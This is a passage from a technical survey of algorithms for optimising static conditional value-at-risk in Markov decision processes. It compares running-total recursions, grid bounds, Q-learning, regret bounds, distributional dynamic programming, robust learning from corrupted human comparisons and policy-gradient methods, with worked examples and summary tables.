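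Godbout and Durand's theorem therefore rules out a uniformly optimal rule based on the state and the risk level, but it leaves open whether some other compact rule could cover all values of α.

### What remains possible for one chosen α

Godbout and Durand advise practitioners to train a separate policy for each risk level they care about. This avoids the conflict between different values of α, but it does not fix value iteration. In the three-action example, value iteration selects the wrong policy even when α = 0.5 is the only level of interest, because that policy's value is still inflated.

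If a Markov policy is optimal for the chosen α, at least one optimal policy has no gap, namely the Markov policy itself. Godbout and Durand hope their conditions will help others derive an exact risk-level algorithm for a single α.

Such an algorithm could try to exclude every policy with a gap, but an optimal plan may need the history. Godbout and Durand leave open whether every history-dependent policy has a risk-dependent version without a gap. The earlier variation on the two-state example shows that some do not. The best plan there, at α = 0.7, gambles in s1 after a loss of 100 and plays safe otherwise, although the level in s1 is 1 in both cases. Action consistency would require the policy to gamble and to play safe at the same level. Any deterministic risk-dependent policy that carries out this plan therefore has a gap, and no other plan matches the plan's CVaR of −5.7.

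A policy with a gap can carry it out, however. Take again the rule that plays safe up to a level of 0.6 and gambles above. In the recursion, the adversary raises the level in s1 to 1 after the loss, because those runs are so bad that it wants them in full. Without the loss it stops at 0.6, since a higher level would make the agent gamble, which at that level would improve the result. The level in s2 is then 0.72. The agent gambles after the loss and plays safe otherwise, exactly as the best plan requires. After the loss the gamble brings the average total to −60, so the recursion's value is

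$$\frac{0.1\times 1\times(-60)+0.4\times 0.6\times 0+0.5\times 0.72\times 10}{0.7}\approx-3.4 .$$

The true CVaR is −5.7, so the gap is about 2.3. Value iteration can return this policy if it breaks the tie at 0.6 in favour of the safe action. An algorithm that accepted only policies without a gap would reject it and return a worse one. The misjudged level is useful here because it lets the agent distinguish two histories that would have the same level if the adversary's weights were correct.

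A gap thus means that the reported value is wrong, but the policy may still be good. A policy with no gap can also be far from optimal. In the three-action example, always playing a2 has no gap at α = 0.5 but falls 50 short of the optimum. For the policy that value iteration returns, however, the recursion's value is an upper bound on the best CVaR, so that policy falls short of the optimum by at most its gap.

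### Detecting a gap

Godbout and Durand also ask how common gaps are and whether this depends on the structure of the MDP, but they have no general answer. Their other main question is whether one can detect a gap without first finding the worst reweighting of whole runs. Checking the conditions for a zero gap requires that reweighting, and finding it already means computing the policy's true CVaR, which would reveal the gap directly.

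They suggest comparing all the risk-dependent policies that lead to the same actions for a given α. These policies have the same true CVaR, and the recursion's value for each is at least that high. If any of them has no gap, the lowest value in the group is correct. In the three-action example at α = 0.5, the policy from value iteration and the policy that always plays a2 lead to the same actions. The recursion gives them values of 100 and 0, and 0 is correct. In the variation with the loss of 100, the suggestion fails for the best plan because every policy in the group has a gap.

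The decomposition theorem provides a more reliable check. The agent's level is treated as a label and included in the state, and the adversary gets a separate level. The policy is then an ordinary fixed policy on a larger set of states, for which the decomposition is exact. In the three-action example, the agent's label in s1 stays at 0.5 and the agent keeps playing a2, while the adversary raises its own level to 1 and brings the value down to 0. This still requires the kind of separate evaluation that Godbout and Durand hoped to avoid, and the extra variable makes the table larger, but it does not require listing every run.

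Later researchers have looked for other recursions. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) cites both the counterexample and its explanation, then returns to the running total. Its method solves for all risk levels in a single run, up to grid error. The paper also describes a 2026 method by Kim and Min that builds a recursion for static CVaR from two functions, one for the value of the tail and one for its probability. According to Muni and colleagues, that method works only for finite horizons and requires the extra work of maintaining both functions.

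## Algorithms that remain, and what each guarantees

### The running-total method on the two-state example

The running-total method of Bäuerle and Ott can still find the best static CVaR itself, since it never uses the exchange that the counterexample refutes. Hau and colleagues state that their results do not affect methods of this kind.

In the two-state example, the agent in s1 plays safe at targets below 33.3 and gambles at higher ones. At α = 0.5, the primal formula turns its average shortfall over both states into a value for each target:

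| Target z | Action in s1 | Average shortfall | z − shortfall / 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | Safe | 0 | −10 |
| 0 | Safe | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Safe | 2.5 | 0 |
| 10 | Safe | 5 | 0 |
| 20 | Safe | 15 | −10 |
| 33.3 | Either | 28.3 | −23.3 |
| 100 | Gamble | 75 | −50 |

The best value is 0, which is the true optimum, and every target from 0 to 10 attains it. The 2015 recursion gives 4.

This tie between targets is harmless. A policy's CVaR is the maximum, over targets z, of z minus 1/α times the policy's average shortfall below z. Its CVaR is therefore at least its value at any single target, so a policy that attains the best value at any one of the tied targets is optimal.

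For the same reason, a coarse set of targets makes the computed value too low, never too high. If the agent tries only −50, −15, 20, 55 and 90, the best target is 20, with a computed value of −10. The agent still plays safe in s1, so its true CVaR is 0, which is better than −10.

### Is the remaining target unbounded?

With bounded rewards and a finite horizon, the table only has to cover a bounded range of this state variable. This answers the usual objection that the variable can take any value, whereas a risk level lies between 0 and 1. Suppose k steps remain and every reward lies between a and b, so that the rest of the run earns between ka and kb. The table then only needs targets from ka to kb, because outside that interval the agent either has nothing left to decide or maximises its average return. The interval at each step is known in advance. In the two-state example it runs from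 −50 to 100.

With discounting, the agent divides its remaining target by γ at every step, which can make the target grow. Muni and colleagues prove that one can clip the target to ±r_max/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest reward in absolute value, without losing optimality. For example, with γ = 0.9, a target of 10 grows to 82 after 20 steps without reward. But if no reward exceeds 1, no continuation can earn more than 10, so the agent acts at 82 exactly as it would at 10.

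The bound no longer applies when runs have neither a fixed length nor a discount factor. *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (2023) shows that when weights accumulate until a run reaches a goal, deciding whether some policy's CVaR passes a given threshold is at least as hard as the Positivity problem. That problem is to decide whether every term of a linear recurrence sequence, such as the Fibonacci numbers, is non-negative. When the paper appeared, nobody had an algorithm that solves the Positivity problem for all sequences.

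The difficulty seems to come from the total more than from CVaR itself. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) studies two other objectives, reaching a set of states and the long-run average reward per step. Adding a CVaR constraint does not raise the computational complexity when there is a single such objective, but the problems become NP-hard when there are several at once.

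### What rounding costs

Even a bounded target is continuous, so a computer has to round something. In *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and round each reward up to a multiple of η. A target that starts as a multiple of η then remains one.

Rounding raises a return by at most Hη over H steps. Wang and colleagues bound the resulting loss in CVaR by Hη/α. The division by α is unnecessary, because lowering every return by Hη lowers CVaR by exactly Hη. For 20 steps, η = 0.001 and α = 0.05, their bound is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the loss cannot exceed 0.02.

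Muni and colleagues round the remaining target instead, for problems with an infinite horizon and discounting. Rounding up makes the agent's task look harder than it is and gives a value L that is too low. Rounding down gives a value U that is too high. If π is the policy from the first table, then

$$L\;\le\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[Z^{\pi}]\;\le\;\max_{\pi'}\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[Z^{\pi'}]\;\le\;U .$$

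The chosen policy's CVaR is therefore guaranteed to be at least L. A cautious user needs such a guarantee, which the 2015 recursion does not provide. The result requires all rewards to have the same sign, but subtracting a constant from every reward achieves this without changing the best policy.

On a grid with spacing Δ, both L and U are within γΔ/((1 − γ)α) of the optimum. This bound can be very loose. For example, if rewards lie between −1 and 0 and γ = 0.99, all returns lie between −100 and 0. With α = 0.05 and a grid of 10,001 targets from −100 to 100, the spacing is 0.02 and the bound is about 40. The division by α is probably avoidable here too, which would reduce the bound to about 2. A user can compute both tables and measure the actual difference between L and U. In Muni and colleagues' test on a simulated robot crossing cratered terrain, this difference shrank towards zero as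 the grid became finer.

### A table that can start from zero

With an infinite horizon, the original recursion gives no reward along the way and uses the shortfall only at the end of the run, which is never reached. A table of zeros therefore satisfies the recursion, and Muni and colleagues prove that no other bounded table does. The correct table W is unbounded, because the shortfall grows with the target. Bäuerle and Ott prove convergence only for starting tables with a suitable shape, such as (z)₊, and an algorithm that starts from zeros stays there instead of converging to W.

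Muni and colleagues solve this by storing how much the agent can reduce its shortfall, D(s,z) = (z)₊ − W(s,z). When the reward depends only on the state and action, the recursion becomes

$$D(s,z)=\max_a\Big\{(z)_+-(z-r(s,a))_+ +\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,D\Big(s',\frac{z-r(s,a)}{\gamma}\Big)\Big\}.$$

The first two terms act as a reward at every step. An agent that needs 10 and earns 4 receives a credit of 4. If it earns 15, the credit is only 10, because the extra 5 does not reduce its shortfall. D is bounded, and the recursion converges to D from any bounded starting table.

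The same change makes Q-learning possible when the transition probabilities are unknown. After each transition, the agent can compute how the reward would have changed every target on the grid, so it updates the estimates for all targets at once. The estimates converge to the grid's solution with probability 1 if the step sizes shrink suitably and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. On the cratered terrain, with 5,000 targets, Q-learning closely matched value iteration at most risk levels. It deviated slightly for α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the best route changes from a corridor near the craters to a longer detour.

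### Learning with a limit on regret

Regret measures how badly an agent performs while it learns, which convergence in the limit does not bound. It is the sum over K episodes of the difference between the best possible CVaR and the CVaR of the policy that the agent used in that episode.

Wang and colleagues bound the regret of CVaR-UCBVI, an algorithm that is given the reward distribution but not the transition probabilities. Before each episode, it estimates these probabilities from past counts and runs the backward recursion over states and remaining targets. It subtracts a bonus from each estimated shortfall, and the bonus is larger for rarely tried actions, which encourages exploration. The algorithm then picks the target with the best value and follows the resulting policy for one episode. It does not need to explore different targets, because the rule for updating them after each reward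 is known.

The bounds below leave out constants, logarithms and terms that grow more slowly with K. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and returns lie between 0 and 1.

| Result | Regret |
|---|---|
| Best earlier bound, from 2022 | √(S³AHK) / α |
| CVaR-UCBVI, simple bonus | √(SAHK) / α |
| CVaR-UCBVI, bonus based on variance | √(SAK) / α |
| The same, if returns have a density bounded away from zero | √(SAK/α) |
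| Lower limit for any algorithm | √(SAK/α) |

The lower bound comes from pairs of problems that are hard to tell apart. Suppose one action pays 1 with probability 1 − α, another pays 1 with probability 1 − α + ε, and both otherwise pay 0. Their CVaRs at level α are 0 and ε/α. This difference is large when α is small, but the agent needs many episodes to detect it because it depends entirely on rare failures.

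At α = 0.05, the general bound for CVaR-UCBVI is about 4.5 times the lower limit. Wang and colleagues could remove this factor only by assuming continuous returns, which rules out the two-state example and every other problem with finitely many outcomes. They left open whether the assumption is necessary.

Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, proved that the same algorithm achieves the better bound without the continuity assumption. The earlier proof needed the chosen target to be close to the α-quantile of the return, which is hard to guarantee when several targets are equally good. Chen's proof only compares the chosen target with a target of 0. A target of 0 has no shortfall and a value of 0, so the chosen target's estimated value is at least 0 and its estimated shortfall is at most α. The true average shortfall is then at most α plus the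 estimation error. Because the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, its variance is no larger than its mean, so the variance is of order α, as the better bound requires.

The full bound also contains the terms SAHK^{1/4}/α and S²AH/α. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term dominates only once K exceeds both S²A²H⁴/α² and S³AH²/α. With ten states, two actions, 20 steps and α = 0.05, the first threshold is about 26 billion episodes. The theorem describes how regret grows in the long run and does little to predict regret over the first few thousand episodes. Computing time is also a limit, because it grows with the square of the number of episodes under the grid spacing that Wang and colleagues recommend.

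### Many states and other objectives

Tables become impractical when there are very many states. *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (Zhao, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) assumes that each transition probability is the inner product of two short vectors, one for the current state and action and one for the next state. The agent has to learn these vectors from candidates that include the true ones. It then plans on the learned model, with the remaining target as an extra variable.

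To come within ε of the best CVaR, the algorithm needs at most about H⁷A²d⁴/(α²ε²) episodes, where d is the length of the vectors. This bound is polynomial and does not depend on the number of states, but it can still be too large to show that the algorithm is practical. For ten steps, two actions, d = 5, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, it is 10¹⁵ episodes before constants and logarithms.

The running total also works for other objectives. An optimised certainty equivalent has the form

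$$\max_z\big\{z+\mathbb{E}[u(Z-z)]\big\}$$

for a suitable concave function u. Setting u(x) = min(x/α, 0) gives CVaR, and other choices give the entropic risk measure and mean-variance models. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2024) shows that an ordinary learning algorithm on the larger state is enough, provided that its value estimates are optimistic.

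In the proof, let V̂(z) be the algorithm's estimate of the best E[u(Z − z)], and let ẑ be the target with the largest z + V̂(z). Because the estimate is optimistic, ẑ + V̂(ẑ) is at least the best certainty equivalent. The agent's policy has a certainty equivalent of at least ẑ plus its true value at ẑ. The agent therefore loses at most the difference between the estimated and true values at ẑ, which ordinary regret bounds already control. For CVaR, the ordinary regret bound grows by a factor of 1/α. Chen shows that the comparison with a target of 0 gives the better dependence on α here too, again without assuming continuous returns.

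Spectral risk measures are weighted averages of CVaRs at several levels. The primal formula gives each level its own target:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha_i}[Z]=\max_{z_1,\dots,z_m}\ \sum_i w_i\Big\{z_i-\frac1{\alpha_i}\mathbb{E}\big[(z_i-Z)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

Once the targets are fixed, the agent minimises the expected value of a function of its total return, so it still needs to track only one running total. But the search over targets becomes harder because it has one dimension per risk level. An investor who gives equal weight to expected wealth and CVaR needs only one target, because expected wealth, which is CVaR at α = 1, needs no target.

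### Storing whole distributions

In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) also keep a running total ("stock") in the state, but their table stores the full distribution of the remaining return. For CVaR, the stock is the remaining target with its sign reversed.

At each state and stock, the algorithm chooses the action whose distribution scores best and stores that distribution. With a finite horizon, each stored distribution comes from one sequence of decisions that an agent could carry out. Stanko and Macek's table could contain distributions that belong to no policy, because it combined the best actions at different risk levels.

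Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that the method works only for scores that meet two conditions. First, if one option scores at least as well as another in every state, it must still do so when the state is random. Static CVaR fails this condition, which is why its preferences reversed between the start and s1. The average shortfall is an expectation, so it meets this condition. Second, discounting must not change how the score ranks options. With a finite horizon, the two conditions are also sufficient, and the method is exact after as many passes as there are steps.

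For infinite horizons with discounting, the proof also requires that small changes in the distribution cause only small changes in the score. The average shortfall meets this condition too, and its error shrinks in proportion to γⁿ after n passes. The probability of earning more than 0 does not meet it. For example, an agent might have to choose at each step between waiting, which earns nothing, and taking a reward of 1 and stopping. Waiting one more step never lowers the probability of eventually earning something, so the algorithm may choose to wait at every step and earn nothing.

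An agent that optimizes only CVaR doesn't need to store distributions, since the average shortfall is a single number, but storing them lets one method cover many objectives. Ávila Pires and colleagues also built a neural-network version and trained it on the video game Pong, where one agent could aim for different final scores depending on its initial stock. The test shows that a network can use the running total, but it did not involve CVaR.

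Methods that learn distributions still need the running total. Muni and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Lim and Malik that earlier risk-sensitive methods, which learn distributions without the running total, optimise neither static nor nested CVaR.

### Rewards inferred from human comparisons

The agent must know its rewards to keep the running total, which is a problem if it has to infer them from human judgements. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) considers an agent that is told after each run only whether a person preferred it to a fixed reference run. An adversary may reverse up to C of these answers. The reward is a linear function of d known features, and the agent updates its target with its current reward estimate.

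A false answer does most damage when it concerns a kind of run that the agent knows little about. The algorithm therefore gives such comparisons less weight, and fixes the weight before it sees the answer. With known transition probabilities, its regret is at most of order

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac K\alpha}+\frac{d\,C}{\kappa\,\alpha},$$

up to logarithms and smaller terms, where κ measures how strongly the answers respond to differences in reward. False answers cost more at low risk levels, because CVaR can multiply the weight of a run in the tail by up to 1/α.

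Ni and Lai tested the algorithm on a two-step problem with nine options at α = 0.2. Over 6,000 episodes with 20 false answers, its mean regret was between 2,603 and 2,700, depending on the type of attack. A version without the weights had regret between 5,367 and 5,505. A third version that ignored the possibility of false answers sometimes did better than both, but its confidence region could miss the true reward. With 80 false answers, the region missed the true reward in all ten trials.

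The theorem assumes that the agent can solve its planning problem exactly, which includes choosing the most optimistic reward. In the experiment, Ni and Lai did this by listing all policies, which is feasible only for very small problems.

### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods avoid the table. They describe the policy by adjustable parameters θ, sample some runs and change θ in the direction that seems to improve the objective. For a fixed target z, the gradient of the primal formula is

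$$-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z-Z)_+\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\text{run})\big],$$

where P_θ(run) is the probability of the run under the current policy.

Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014) use this idea in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* to minimise expected cost subject to a limit on CVaR. Their algorithm adjusts the target fastest, the policy more slowly and the penalty for exceeding the limit slowest. They prove that it converges to a local saddle point, where no small change to the policy or target helps at the current penalty, though a better policy may exist elsewhere.

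The two-state example shows how an agent can get stuck. Let d be the probability of gambling in s1, and take α = 0.8, where gambling is optimal:

| Probability of gambling | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR | 3.75 | 1.56 | −0.63 | −2.08 | 1.25 | 6.25 |

An agent that starts at d = 0.5 and always moves in the direction that increases CVaR ends at the safe action, with a CVaR of 3.75. It would have to start above d = 2/3 to reach a CVaR of 6.25. This happens because CVaR is convex in mixtures, with its lowest point between the two pure actions.

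Many policy-gradient methods also consider only Markov policies. In the earlier variation with a possible loss of 100, such policies achieve at most −11.4, while the best policy achieves −5.7. Giving the policy the remaining target as an input removes this restriction. Chow and Ghavamzadeh do this in their actor-critic algorithms, which also learn a value function and update after every step. They developed these algorithms because gradients estimated from whole runs can vary greatly, especially when runs are long.

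Another problem is that runs above the target contribute nothing to the gradient, so the agent doesn't learn from its successes. At α = 0.05 and with the best target, these runs make up about 95% of the sample. *Return Capping* (2025) proposes keeping every run but capping its return, and proves that this leaves the CVaR problem unchanged if the cap is correct.

The reason follows from the running-total method. A return capped at c equals c − (c − Z)₊, so maximising the average capped return is the same as minimising the average shortfall below c. In the two-state example at α = 0.5, a cap of 10 reduces the gamble's average in s1 from 40 to −14, so the agent correctly prefers the safe action. With any cap above 33.3, it would gamble. The right cap depends on the optimal policy, which the agent does not know in advance. So although capping uses the data better, the agent can still end up at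 a local optimum.

### What the risk-level recursion is still good for

The recursion remains exact for evaluating a policy that ignores the risk level, and one pass gives that policy's CVaR at every level, up to grid error. As a search for the best policy, it gives only an upper bound. Even so, a user who has already run it can check the result. Let π̂ be the policy it returns and V̂ the value it reports. Then

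$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[Z^{\hat\pi}]\;\le\;\max_\pi\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[Z^\pi]\;\le\;\hat V(s_0,\alpha).$$

If the two ends are equal, π̂ is optimal. This check is an inference from the two inequalities, and Hau and colleagues do not propose it.

In the three-action example at α = 0.8, the recursion reports 162.5, and its policy, the large gamble, has a true CVaR of 162.5. These two values bound the optimum, so the policy is optimal. At α = 0.5, the bounds are 0 and 100, and the optimum is 50. The user can tell from the gap that something may be wrong, but not which bound is inaccurate.

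A finer grid cannot close this bracket. The two tables of Muni and colleagues also bracket the optimum, but their gap vanishes as the grid becomes finer, so they are the better choice for a new computation.

The lower end must come from a separate evaluation of π̂, since the recursion can give the wrong value for its own policy. The simplest way is to choose a target first and then estimate the average shortfall by simulation, using fresh runs. Choosing the target that looks best on the same runs biases the estimate of CVaR upwards.

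### The methods compared

Nested CVaR belongs in this comparison only as an alternative objective to static CVaR. Bäuerle and Glauner give an exact recursion for it, and *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2023) gives regret bounds for a wider family of risk measures applied step by step. The VaR recursion is also exact, but its objective is a quantile rather than CVaR.

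| Method | Objective | Guarantee | Cost | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total, exact | Static CVaR | Best value and policy | Recursion over states and targets, then a search over targets | Possible totals can grow exponentially with the horizon |
| Running total on a grid | Static CVaR | Lower and upper bounds that converge to the optimum | One update per state, target and action in each pass | Known model, small state space, rewards of one sign |
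| Q-learning on the same grid | Static CVaR | Converges to the grid's solution | Updates every target after each transition | No bound on learning time |
| CVaR-UCBVI | Static CVaR | Regret of order √(SAK/α), plus smaller terms | Time grows with K² | Small state space, known reward distributions |
| Low-rank learning | Static CVaR | Within ε of the optimum | About H⁷A²d⁴/(α²ε²) episodes | Candidates must include the true model |
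| Reduction to ordinary learning | Optimised certainty equivalents, including static CVaR | Carries over the ordinary regret bound | Ordinary learning on a larger state | Needs optimistic value estimates |
| Distributional dynamic programming | Static CVaR and many others | Exact for finite horizons, error of order γⁿ with discounting | One distribution per state and total | Objective must meet the stated conditions |
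| Weighted human comparisons | Static CVaR of an inferred reward | Regret of order √(K/α) + C/α for known transitions | Exact planning in every episode | Linear rewards, known limit on false answers |
| Policy gradients | Static CVaR, alone or as a constraint | Local optimum at best | Many runs, most of them unused without capping | Result depends on the starting policy |
| Risk-level recursion, fixed policy | Static CVaR of that policy | Exact, up to grid error | One minimisation per state and level | Policy must ignore the risk level |
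| Risk-level value iteration | Static CVaR | Upper bound on the best value | One minimisation per state, level and action | Its policy can be arbitrarily bad |
| Nested CVaR | CVaR applied at every step | Best policy for that objective | Recursion on the original states | Does not measure the worst fraction of whole runs |
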